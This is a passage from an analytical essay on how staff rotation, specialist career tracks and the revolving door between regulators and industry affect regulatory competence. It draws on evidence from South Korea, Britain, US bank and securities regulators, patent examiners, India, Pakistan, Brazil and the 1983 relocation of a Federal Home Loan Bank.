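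The calculation also leaves out a good deal, including the skills officials carry between posts. Suppose an official moves every two years and arrives at each post already knowing half of what it requires. If learning the job from nothing would take her two years, she is fully competent after one. She averages 75 per cent competence in the first year and 100 in the second, or about 88 per cent overall, slightly better than someone who starts from nothing and stays for seven years. Moving between related posts can therefore cause little loss of competence, which supports the recommendation in *A Study on Job Rotation in Civil Service* that South Korean ministries rotate officials within their specialities.

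Knowledge also goes out of date. In *How Do Governments Learn?*, Kattel describes expertise as slow to acquire and mostly gained through years of study at the start, which suits governments badly when their surroundings change fast. Suppose an official's competence rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent in her first year, then falls by ten points a year without further study. She averages 77 per cent over a three-year posting, but only 67 over seven years. If she instead spends a tenth of her time keeping up after the first year, and so works at a steady 90 per cent, her seven-year average is 84. In a field that changes quickly, a long posting needs to include time for study.

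Finally, the model is based on the assumption that everyone learns. If Gailmard and Patty are right, some officials on short postings will not try to learn, and the figures for two-year postings are too favourable. But the model also leaves out every benefit of rotation, including protection against capture through long contact with a company. Measuring how much agencies lose requires natural experiments, in which staff leave for reasons unrelated to their unit's work.

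### South Korea's specialist track

South Korea has tried twice to put this argument into practice. According to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Specialized Public Officials*, the ministry began its first scheme in 2017 because it thought rotation had left officials with too little expertise and too little responsibility for their work. The scheme created a specialist track that lets officials win promotion while staying in one technical field. It merged grades 3 to 5, on a scale from 9 at the bottom to 1 at the top, into two specialist grades. Officials became candidates for promotion once they had enough assessment points.

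The scheme survived and slowly spread. At one stage it had about 200 officials in nine institutions. By May 2026 it covered 12 fields in 11 ministries and agencies, according to Financial News' *Top-performing Grade 6 civil servants to be fast-tracked to Grade 5* (2026). Several of these fields, such as financial supervision, food safety and air quality, were the work of technical regulators. Others included weather forecasting and analysis of information about North Korea. Local governments had a similar option, but *지방공무원 직위분류제 확대 방안*, a study by the Korea Research Institute for Local Administration, found that most lower-tier authorities had not adopted it. Among those that had, officials took little interest in the specialist posts, and the rotation of other staff hindered its use.

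The second attempt came on 29 April 2026, when Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, announced that specialists in fields such as AI, international trade and labour inspection would be exempt from rotation and serve for at least seven years. Asia Business Daily's *Grade 5 Promotions to Be Fast-Tracked After 10 Years* (2026) gives the targets as 700 specialists in 2026 and more than 1,200 by 2028. Draft decrees on 11 May opened the track to working-level officials in grades 6 and 7 through a new rank of associate specialist. To qualify, officials need at least three years' experience in the field and must pass a selection exam. The cabinet approved the decrees on 23 June (황, 2026, *일 잘하는 공무원 '5급 조기승진' 혜택…경력채용 조건도 완화*).

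The specialist track is still small. Kim (2026), in *Why Are Specialized Civil Servants Resigning in Droves?*, reports that 56,781 people left public service in 2025, a rate of 4.4 per cent. That implies a workforce of about 1.3 million, including teachers and police, of which specialists would make up roughly one in a thousand. Their small number may not matter if they hold the right posts, since a few dozen good examiners can make a large difference to a financial supervisor.

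A greater worry is whether the specialists will stay. In an opinion column about specialised officials in general, rather than the 2017 scheme, Kim writes that they often last less than five years, and blames low pay and a rigid culture that does not respect expertise. If Kim is right, a seven-year rule will not produce seven-year postings. With a two-year learning period, specialists who leave after four years average 75 per cent competence, against 86 per cent for those who serve all seven.

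Kim also reports that specialists are more committed when their expertise makes a real contribution to policy, which fits Gailmard and Patty's argument about discretion. The government's announcements focused on tenure, selection and training, and included little about how much say specialists would have over decisions in their field. An associate specialist has job security but lacks discretion if a newly arrived generalist director can overrule her without explanation.

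The same package also rewards officials for moving. Its fast track would promote 100 grade 6 officials to grade 5 in 2026 and place them in key policy departments, and officials who go on exchange to another ministry can cut up to a year from their wait for promotion. Ambitious grade 6 officials may well conclude that the specialist track is the slower route to promotion. The police are moving in the opposite direction from the specialist track, with plans to introduce rotation in the first half of 2027 after a murder case in Gwangju (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *내년 상반기 '순환인사제'*). They will also permanently bar officers disciplined for collusion from returning to their original force.

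*AI will put premium on human judgment in Korea's civil service* (Lee, 2026) reports the personnel minister's view that officials will have to exercise more independent judgement as AI takes over routine tasks. That would be another reason to value experience, because the work left to people would be the part that takes longest to learn, although AI may also help them learn it faster.

### Paying British officials to stay

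Many British officials move to earn more, so proposals there concentrate on pay. Sasse writes in *The government is right to want to reduce civil service turnover* that a switch to another team or department could bring a 10 per cent raise. At that rate, someone who moved three times in six years could earn a third more than an equally able colleague who stayed. Lord Freud, welfare minister from 2010 to 2016, said he had watched the third, fourth and fifth generation of officials pass through one policy area, with "no corporate knowledge retained".

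Sasse proposes targeted pay progression, meaning raises within a post for people who perform well and add to their skills. Before 2010 most officials' pay went up every year regardless of performance, which was expensive and gave them little reason to do better. Targeted raises avoid that fault, but managers have to judge who has earned one, and staff have to accept their judgement as fair. The government has now introduced pay progression for senior officials, which will be an early test of both.

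If a raise depends on staying at the same desk, a bank examiner loses it by moving from credit risk to market risk, even though she keeps most of what she knows. If it depends on skill in bank supervision, she can move and still have a reason to remain in the field. In Gailmard and Patty's terms, higher government pay reduces what an official gives up by staying. But pay high enough to beat outside offers would also keep the slackers, and nothing in the model would make them learn. Tying raises to a test of skill is an attempt to solve that problem.

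### Narrowness, promotion and weak units

Critics say specialist careers produce narrow people. An official who has spent fifteen years on the strength of reactor pressure vessels may treat every safety question as a question about pressure vessels, and she may not know how to get a rule through a ministry. The Swedish nuclear regulator dealt with this by requiring the heads of its offices to work as generalists, understand how government authorities function and follow developments abroad, while still ranking expertise first for all staff. South Korea sends some specialists with at least three years' experience to study overseas for one or two years, according to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Professional Civil Servant Competitiveness Program*. Broadening an engineer in these ways seems easier than teaching reactor physics to a generalist in her forties, though nobody has measured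 the difference.

Promotion is harder to fix. Most civil services pay more to people who manage more, and a small technical field has few managers. Spread evenly over 12 fields, South Korea's 700 specialists would come to about 58 in each. If ten of those posts were senior and their holders kept them for seven years, one or two would fall vacant each year. Merging three grades into two, as the 2017 scheme did, removes the pressure to move for a title, but it also removes a promotion step that ordinary officials still have. The usual solution is to let senior specialists earn as much as managers without managing anyone, but ministries with tight pay budgets tend to find the cost hard to defend.

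Long postings also do harm in a badly run office, since a poor manager or a unit whose work has dried up is easier to bear for two years than for seven. Sasse notes that rapid turnover in Britain is a London problem, and that officials elsewhere stay too long and become unproductive because they have few chances to progress. Specialists may suffer more than others, since Kim describes them as especially sensitive to leadership and to unfairness. Regulators can limit this harm and keep most of the benefit by committing an official to a field and letting her change teams within it. South Korea's requirement of three years' experience before entry also helps, because by then both she and her employer have some idea whether she suits the work.

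The case for long-serving specialists does not account for people who stay because nobody else wants them. In Gailmard and Patty's model only committed experts remain, but that result depends on outside pay rising little with expertise. Where companies pay heavily for skill, as in finance and AI, the best specialists get the best offers, and a long-serving team may gradually be left with those who got none. Regular assessment can catch some of this, but only if somebody senior still knows the subject well enough to judge.

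## The case for exchange with industry

An agency that cannot match private pay can still recruit good specialists if it accepts that many of them will leave. Supporters of exchange with industry therefore propose hiring people from companies for a few years and letting them go back. This movement between a regulator and the companies it regulates is commonly called the revolving door, usually as a criticism.

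Like a move between related posts, exchange with industry brings in someone who already knows part of the job. A recruit from industry who knows half of a job that takes two years to learn averages about 92 per cent of full competence over a three-year stay, against 67 per cent for a beginner. In a field that changes quickly, her knowledge may also be more current than that of colleagues who left industry a decade ago. But she does not know the agency's past decisions, so she still depends on its records and on people who stayed.

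Exchange can also let agencies hire specialists for less. Suppose a specialist could earn 150 a year in industry and 100 at the agency. Five years at the agency would cost her 250 in lost pay. If the experience then adds 15 a year to her industry pay for twenty years, she gets back 300, so she takes the job, and her later employers in effect pay part of her government salary. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) favour restrictions and argue that closing the revolving door can prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. But they concede that officials might then demand higher salaries and that companies would lose useful expertise.

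### Quid pro quo and regulatory schooling

Economists disagree about how the prospect of a job in industry changes an official's behaviour while she is in government. In the quid pro quo account, she goes easy on companies that might hire her, and the reward is a job instead of a bribe. The job is usually legal and her colleagues can see the company give it, so the promise is easier to trust than that of a secret payment. This requires no explicit deal, because she may simply prefer not to annoy someone she will soon ask for work.

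In the regulatory schooling account, companies hire former officials for what they know about the rules and how the agency applies them. An official who wants such a job therefore has reason to learn the subject thoroughly and to show her knowledge by winning difficult cases. But she may also prefer complicated rules, because she expects to earn her living by explaining them.

The disagreement is about whether companies hire former regulators for their knowledge or their influence, and hiring figures alone cannot settle it. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) reports that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to their industry, on days when the firms announced the hiring of a former regulator. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that companies appoint 10 to 29 per cent more former regulators after the rules that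 apply to those companies tighten markedly. Strict rules make both expertise and contacts at the agency more valuable.

### The careers of bank regulators

The largest study of these careers in banking is *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014). They searched a professional networking website for everyone who listed a job at the Federal Reserve, another federal bank regulator or a state banking department, and tracked the job moves of the 34,064 people they found year by year from 1988 to 2013. For comparison, they drew an equal number of people who had worked for the same employers but never for a regulator.

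Moves between bank regulation and the private sector, in both directions, came to about 9 per cent of the sample a year, while about 20 per cent of the comparison group changed jobs. In the data up to 2006, the share of people leaving for the private sector averaged 2.4 per cent a year and fell by about 1.35 percentage points around a recession, while arrivals hardly changed. Arrivals rose strongly only after the 2008 financial crisis, when new laws gave regulators more work. An agency with this pattern loses people fastest in a boom, when banks may be making the loans that later go bad.

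People with a master's degree, a law degree or a doctorate spent about two years less in regulation than others, a large difference given a median stay of six years. Retention fell over time. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008.

Those two percentages come from a straight line that Lucca and colleagues fitted through all the starting years. The line falls by 1.2 percentage points a year, or 0.9 after allowing for education and seniority, so a changing mix of staff may account for about a quarter of the decline. The use of online CVs may exaggerate the rest, because someone who spent a year at a regulator in 1988 had 25 years to drop the job from her CV, while someone who did so in 2008 had only a few. Most of the profiles also came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who do not supervise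 banks.

To compare the two accounts, Lucca and colleagues counted severe enforcement orders, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice, by agency, state and year. They reasoned that if officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should leave for banks when enforcement was heavy. Slightly more left, and the increase in arrivals was about six times the increase in departures. This fits the schooling account, in which people join when there is new expertise to gain and leave when employers will pay well for it. In earlier work with Sumit Agarwal, the same three economists found that state regulators lost more staff to the private sector when the regulators gave banks harsher ratings.

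Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve". A bank under heavy enforcement also has the most use for someone with contacts at the agency, so the quid pro quo account could predict the same departures. The counts cover whole agencies, so they cannot show whether the people who left had been lenient. The retention figures are more useful for policy. Based on them, Lucca and colleagues warn that restricting moves to industry without changing anything else about the job could make it even harder for agencies to hire and keep good people.

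### Securities lawyers and patent examiners

A better test links an individual official's decisions to her next employer. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) does this for trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. It covers 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 per cent were still at the SEC, 31 per cent had joined private law firms and 11 per cent had gone elsewhere. The study measures toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the chief executive personally.

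SEC lawyers who later left for law firms won higher damages than other SEC lawyers in cases that involved damages, and did about as well on the remaining measures. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC were the toughest. Moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile of firms, ranked by how much of this work they did, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The clear difference appeared only among lawyers who joined specialists in SEC cases. If the explanation were that abler lawyers win more and get better offers, it should have appeared among all those who left for good firms.

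There were some signs of leniency. Lawyers bound for these specialist firms had weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only what happens after the SEC files a civil case. A lawyer who wanted to help a company might do better to prevent the filing, and the SEC does not publish the investigations it drops. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of this in heavily publicised cases, which the SEC would find hard to drop, and found no extra leniency there.

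The result was different for patent examiners. The US patent office sends each application to a unit that specialises in the technology and assigns it almost at random within the unit. Many examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them, a gap of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in an office that granted 63 per cent of applications overall.

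Tabakovic and Wollmann allowed for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was in general, so neither can explain the gap. Another possibility is that examiners join firms whose work has impressed them, but further results count against it:

- Examiners who later left for law firms were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer.
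- They favoured firms near the university where they had studied, which they had chosen before joining the office. Examiners who stayed did not.
- The gap averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak ones, when firms were hiring fewer people.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations in later patents, a common though rough measure of quality.

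When no likely employer was involved, the patents these same examiners granted received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' did. They may have been better at the job in general and worse only when their own prospects were at stake. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think their results alone justify restricting where examiners can work afterwards, since a ban might put off talented people or remove a reason to work hard.

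### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars former officials from taking certain jobs or contacting their old agency for a set time after they leave government. For one year, a senior American official may not contact her former agency on behalf of anyone else, on any matter, but she may advise her new colleagues before they contact it. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, was under this rule when he joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, published by the Washington watchdog group POGO, noted that he could still give valuable advice behind the scenes. A stricter rule bars former bank regulators for a year from any paid work for a bank they supervised.

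The general one-year rule applies only to officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used this threshold to estimate how much officials value the option of leaving. In about 22 million yearly payroll records from 2004 to 2021, they found unusually large numbers of people paid just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 per cent of the officials there who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold stayed below it, giving up as much as $6,400 a year. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2014, and its staff started to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, finds that congressional staff responded in the same way to a 2007 law with a similar pay threshold.

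The end of the SEC's exemption also changed enforcement. Lawyers paid just above the threshold, whose job prospects outside the agency had worsened, began to bring more cases, and more contested ones, than those just below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues take this as support for the quid pro quo account, because officials with less to gain from industry became stricter. But the share of lawyers in the sample below the threshold rose from 64 to 94 per cent. The few who remained above it were probably those least interested in leaving, and may have been keener on enforcement anyway.

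Cooling-off periods make recruitment harder. The specialist in the earlier example gave up 250 in pay to gain 300 later, a net gain of 50. If a ban cuts her earnings in the first year after leaving from 165 to 100, that gain becomes a loss of 15. The agency would have to pay her 3 more in each of her five years to make up the loss. This is a small rise for one person, but an agency on a fixed government pay scale may not be able to offer it.

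Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model based on their payroll estimates to predict how different policies would affect leniency and the number of people willing to work for these agencies.

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year rule | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the expected cost to an official of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50.2% | −4.1% |

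Longer bans do little in this model because officials can avoid them by keeping their pay below the threshold, whereas they cannot avoid closer monitoring. The model assumes that leniency raises an official's later pay, so it cannot test the schooling account. It also predicts the number of recruits but not their quality, and a ban is most likely to deter those with the best outside offers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite research on American states that restricted the later jobs of utility regulators. Industrial electricity prices fell for a time, but household and commercial prices did not change, and the regulators served shorter terms.

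A single rule for a whole government also treats very different agencies alike. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) covers 6,430 directors and executives of the large companies in the S&P 500 share index. Of these, 495 had worked in government, including 65 at the Federal Reserve but few or none at the Environmental Protection Agency or the aviation regulator. Only 128 of the 495 had moved within the same sector. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo recommend restrictions that vary with the agency and the new job. De Chiara and Schwarz also prefer a conditional restriction to a complete ban, because it leaves skilled officials some attractive jobs to move to.

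### When each account holds

The results for lawyers and examiners differ partly because their future employers want different things. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC gets more work when the SEC is tough, so an SEC lawyer can be strict without harming her future employer. A patent firm, by contrast, wants its applications granted. The schooling account is therefore more plausible when former officials join advisers who sell knowledge of the rules, and the quid pro quo account is more plausible when they join the company whose application or inspection they handled. A bank examiner who joins a bank, or a medicines reviewer who joins a manufacturer, is closer to the patent examiner.

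Who else sees the decision also matters. A patent examiner works largely alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe her supervisor's approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". An SEC lawyer in court faces opposing lawyers and a judge, and the outcome is public, so good work builds a reputation and a suspicious concession may attract attention. Senior officials also work in public view. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior federal regulators who had moved between government and business issued more regulation, enforced it more strictly and managed more complex rules than those who had not. The complexity fits the less flattering side of the schooling account, in which regulators favor complex rules because expertise in them is valuable to future employers.

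An official can favour a future employer only if she has some idea who it will be. In an industry with hundreds of firms, most of her cases will involve companies she will never work for. Where there are only a few firms, as in nuclear power or among the developers of the most advanced AI systems, almost every case involves a possible employer. Agencies that regulate such industries have more reason to require a second reviewer who does not expect to leave.

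Recruits from industry may also favour the companies they came from. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest, though they had only 195 pairings of lawyers and cases. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee did find a bias among industry recruits who reviewed company filings at the SEC. They report in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the bias faded as reviewers spent several years in the agency. This is a problem for short stays, because a recruit who leaves after two or three years may spend most of that time while her old loyalties are strongest. The risk is greater if she is on secondment and her old employer is keeping her job open, as with the utility staff who worked at Japan's nuclear regulator.

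An agency can reduce these risks by keeping recruits away from their former employers' cases and by limiting their number. If a third of a team serves three-year terms, about one person in nine leaves each year at the end of a term, and most of the team can still explain earlier decisions. If everyone serves three-year terms, a third of the team leaves each year, and nobody on it will have taken part in a decision made more than three years ago.

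## Effects of staff moves and losses in civil services and bank supervision

Able staff leave failing offices, and ministers send trusted officials to offices already in trouble, so an office with high turnover may do badly for reasons other than the turnover. The most useful studies of what agencies lose when staff move therefore use moves with an outside cause, such as a close election, a lottery or the relocation of a headquarters.

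The effects also depend on whether the employer planned the move. An employer that plans a move chooses who goes and when, and usually has a successor waiting, whereas employees who decide to leave may go at the same time as colleagues, and their posts may stay empty for months. Harm from unplanned exits is a reason to worry about pay and recruitment, but it does not prove that scheduled rotation does harm.

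### Planned moves in India and Pakistan

The Indian Administrative Service runs India's districts and fills the senior posts in its state governments. State politicians cannot hire, dismiss or demote its officers, but they can transfer them, and often do. Iyer and Mani (2012), in *Traveling Agents*, followed 2,802 officers in 19 states between 1980 and 2004. An officer had a 53 per cent chance of starting a new post in any given year. The average posting lasted 16 months, although official bodies had recommended three to five years. Frequent transfers continue. CUTS CCIER's *Governance Shuffle* reports that Rajasthan transferred 62 officers in June 2025, including 11 district heads.

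To estimate how many transfers were political, Iyer and Mani looked at what happened when a state got a new chief minister, the head of its government. An officer's chance of being transferred rose by about 5 percentage points that year, and most of the extra transfers came within four months of the change. States changed their chief minister about once every three years, so these extra transfers account for less than 2 points of the 53 percent yearly average. Other transfers may also have been political, since a chief minister can order one at any time, but this method cannot detect them.

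A change of chief minister raised the chance of a transfer by about 2 percentage points less for the most able officers, those who had ranked in the top 20 of their entry group after initial training. Iyer and Mani explain this with a model in which politicians want both good work and control. In the model, a new chief minister keeps the most capable officers in important posts, whatever their views, and replaces the other party's loyalists with his own. Junior officers can therefore get ahead either by becoming good at the job or by attaching themselves to a party, and those who find expertise hard to acquire choose the party. As a result, fewer officers develop expertise than if only skill earned the best posts.

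The career records fit this account fairly well. Top-ranked officers spent more time in training, but over their careers they were no more likely than others to hold important posts. In Uttar Pradesh, where parties appealed to voters by caste, officers were more likely to hold important posts if they shared the caste of the chief minister's main supporters.

Iyer and Mani found no systematic difference in road building or immunisation between districts with many transfers and districts with few. This is only weak evidence that transfers are harmless. The average posting lasted 16 months, so the comparison is mostly between short postings and even shorter ones, and it does not show what a district would achieve under an officer who stayed for five years. If transfers discourage officers from learning, the damage would affect the whole service and would not appear as a gap between districts.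 District officers are also general administrators, responsible for law and order, disaster relief and development spending, so their work is much closer to that of an ordinary ministry than to that of a nuclear inspectorate.

An experiment in Pakistan found that planned moves can raise performance when officials know in advance what will decide them. In *Making Moves Matter*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019) worked with 525 property tax inspectors in the province of Punjab. Each inspector ran a "circle" of 2,000 to 10,000 properties, identifying taxable buildings, setting the tax and collecting it. The researchers divided the circles into groups of about ten and randomly chose half of the groups. They told the inspectors in those groups that, at the end of the year, the one whose circle had improved most would have first choice of the group's circles, the second best would choose next, and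 so on. In the other groups, postings went on as before.

In the groups chosen to compete for postings, revenue was about 5 per cent higher in the first year and about 9 per cent higher in the second. The first figure implies that revenue grew by roughly 17 per cent in those groups, against 12 per cent elsewhere. The first-year gain came before any inspector had moved, so it was an effect of the promised postings. In an earlier trial in much the same places, the same economists had paid inspectors a share of the extra tax they collected, and revenue rose by about 9 per cent. By its second year, the postings scheme was raising revenue by about as much without any extra spending on pay.

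Despite the reshuffles, revenue stayed higher in the second year, even among inspectors who were no longer competing, partly because buildings they had added to the tax roll continued to be taxed. But inspectors who went through the scheme two years in a row did no better than those who went through it once. Khan and colleagues suggest that the risk of losing a newly won posting may discourage inspectors, and they recommend using such schemes only occasionally.

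Technical regulators could copy only part of the Punjab scheme. An inspector who changed circles lost his local knowledge but kept doing the same kind of work. Many inspectors also liked the circle they had, so the reward was often the right to stay there. Like any reward for measured output, the scheme suits tax collection better than safety reviews. It is also risky where officials and companies collude, as people in Punjab widely believe that inspectors and taxpayers do. Some circles may be popular because they offer the best bribes, and the scheme would then give them to the inspectors with the best results. If a bank supervisor let its best examiners choose their banks, they might choose the ones they hoped to work for.

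### Replacements after elections in Brazil

The Indian and Pakistani moves kept experienced officials in the same service. In Brazilian towns, a new mayor may replace people, and the timing depends on elections rather than the needs of the service. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, used this timing to measure how such replacements affect schools. Municipalities run 68 per cent of Brazil's primary schools, and politicians appoint about 60 per cent of the head teachers in them. About two-thirds of the teachers have secure jobs, but the municipality can move them between schools.

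Akhtari and colleagues compared Brazilian towns where the ruling party had narrowly lost the 2008 or 2012 mayoral election with towns where it had narrowly won. Towns that vote out a party may already have declining schools, but when a few votes decide the result, luck largely determines which group a town falls into. One year after the election, the share of head teachers who had been replaced was 28 percentage points higher in towns with a new party, and the share of teachers replaced was 11 points higher. Test scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower for fourth-graders and 0.05 lower for eighth-graders, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). A loss of this size would move the median pupil to about the 47th or 48th percentile nationally, and is roughly a third of the gain from the most successful school reforms.

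That average covers every municipal school, including those that kept their staff. If the whole loss had occurred in the extra 28 schools in every hundred that changed head teacher, their scores would have dropped by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. But many teachers changed as well, so the loss was probably smaller at each school and spread across more schools.

Akhtari and colleagues checked other explanations. In schools that the municipality did not control, a new party in the mayor's office changed neither staff nor scores, which rules out a local recession or a crime wave as the cause. Spending did not fall, and education's share of the budget rose for a time. The effect on municipal schools was much the same whether the new party was on the left or the right.

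New head teachers had less experience in the role and new teachers had less education, but these differences explain only part of the drop in scores. Staff in towns with a new party were also more likely to report missing school programmes, less teacher training and less cooperation among colleagues. The schools seem to have suffered from both weaker replacements and the disruption itself. Scheduled rotation can also cause disruption, but it would not necessarily bring weaker replacements, since a ministry can replace one trained official with another.

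The Brazilian result may not hold in other countries. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced it and applied the same method to Chile, where a change of party had no effect on test scores. The Chilean result is hard to interpret without knowing how many teachers and head teachers new mayors there replaced. If they replaced few, it would support the view that staff losses caused the harm in Brazil.

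### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

The clearest evidence on unplanned staff departures from a regulator comes from American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In 1980 they held about half of all American mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks oversaw them under a board in Washington. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied what happened when one of the twelve suddenly lost nearly all its supervisors.

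The system had two kinds of staff. Examiners worked for the board in Washington and checked thrifts' accounts for breaches of the rules, but did not judge whether the loans were sound. Supervisors, who worked for the regional banks, did most of the work that needed judgement. They visited thrifts, assessed the quality of loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to correct problems.

The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and its bank was in Little Rock. Texans had wanted the bank since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked them until their own influence declined. In 1983 the board approved a move to Dallas, chiefly for its better transport links, and the bank moved only a few months later, in September. It offered its staff little help with the cost of moving. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned,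 including the chief. The 11 who stayed were nearly all clerical staff or junior assistants, and only two were field supervisors. These two divided the district along the Red River and had to cover 550,000 square miles and nearly 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three thrifts.

The bank's president had warned Washington before the move that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market", and normal supervision did not return for about two years. Recruits needed training, and a government order to cut staff at the end of 1983 made it harder to attract them. Fewer of the examiners left, but the move disrupted their work too. In the 1984 fiscal year, 43 per cent of the district's examiners were trainees, against 22 per cent nationally. The number of examinations per thrift fell by 28 per cent in the year after the move, and most of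 the rest lasted part of a day instead of several days.

The move was an unusually clean natural experiment because the reason for it had nothing to do with the health of the district's thrifts, and the rules did not change. Kandrac and Schlusche studied only the district's federally chartered thrifts, about 170 in all, because federal thrifts faced the same rules in every state. The study measured risk by the share of a thrift's assets in three kinds of investment that Congress had recently made easier for thrifts to hold: loans on commercial property, loans to buy and develop land, and stakes in subsidiaries that did business the thrift itself could not do. Until 1980, the board had required thrifts to hold capital of 7 or 8 per cent against the two kinds of loan, compared with 3 per cent against ordinary house mortgages.

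Their method, difference in differences, subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Suppose risky assets rose from 10 to 17 per cent of the total in the ninth district and from 7 to 9 per cent elsewhere. The increases are 7 and 2 points, so the method attributes the 5-point difference to the loss of supervision. This is valid only if the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, as it had before the move.

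| Comparison | Extra rise in risky assets, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ninth district and all other districts | 5.0 |
| The same, allowing for local economies and thrifts' finances | 3.3 to 3.6 |
| Arkansas and Missouri | 4.7 to 9.1 |
| Texas and the rest of the ninth district | No clear difference |
| Commercial banks in the ninth district and elsewhere | No clear difference |

The first two rows are averages over the period after the move. The gap kept widening and passed 7 percentage points by the end of 1985. Before the move, risky assets made up 9.8 per cent of the average ninth-district thrift's total assets, so even the smallest estimate amounts to an increase of a third. Kandrac and Schlusche found similar results when they compared the district only with the neighbouring Atlanta district, and when they paired each thrift with its closest match elsewhere on age, size, loans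 and 12 other characteristics.

The most obvious alternative explanation is oil. Texas and Louisiana had a property boom driven by high oil prices, and the price was falling by the mid-1980s. The comparison between Arkansas and Missouri addresses this, because oil made up only about 2 per cent of the Arkansas economy and a similarly small part of Missouri's. The Texas comparison shows that thrifts across the district behaved alike. Commercial banks in the same local economies could make the same property loans, but they answered to different supervisors, who had not moved, and the banks' behaviour did not change.

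The thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than those elsewhere. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly relative to their assets, but only because of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, the ratio fell by about a percentage point. Across the industry, capital without such items averaged less than 1 per cent of assets in the mid-1980s. At that level, a thrift that had put an extra 5 per cent of its assets into risky property loans would have lost all its capital if a fifth of those loans had gone bad.

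### Emergency examinations and failures

At the start of 1986, the board in Washington arranged for ten of the other eleven districts to lend the ninth district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. Examinations that year more than tripled from 1985, and enforcement actions rose by 76 per cent. Staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. Thrifts stopped adding to their extra risky assets when the borrowed staff arrived.

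Much of the damage had been done by then. Kandrac and Schlusche used data on thrifts outside the district to estimate how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure, then applied those estimates to the extra risk inside it. They found that the extra risk would raise the odds of failure by 30 per cent, and the probability from 26 to about 31 per cent. They estimated that this led to about 24 additional failures and a loss to the deposit insurance fund of $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars.

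Those two figures are rougher than the estimates of risk-taking, and Kandrac and Schlusche describe the calculation as naive. An increase of five percentage points among the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts would be about nine failures, so the figure of 24 seems to cover all of the district's nearly 500 thrifts, including state-chartered ones that the main comparison left out. The dollar figure also assumes that each extra failure cost as much as the district's average failure.

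Between 1983 and 1990, failures in the district cost the insurance fund 81 per cent of the failed thrifts' assets, against 36 per cent in the next most expensive district. After adjusting for local conditions and the thrifts' finances, Kandrac and Schlusche still found a gap of about 30 percentage points. Buyers of failed thrifts took over a smaller share of their assets than elsewhere. The odds that a failed thrift had been short of capital a year earlier were also two to three times higher, and regulators had let these thrifts stay open and lose more money.

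Too few institutions failed before 1983 for a before-and-after comparison, so this part of the evidence compares districts. The collapse of the Texas property market later in the decade must have made failures there costlier. Commercial banks again provide a partial check, since their failures in the same district were only the seventh most expensive of the twelve districts.

### Lost capacity, field knowledge and memory

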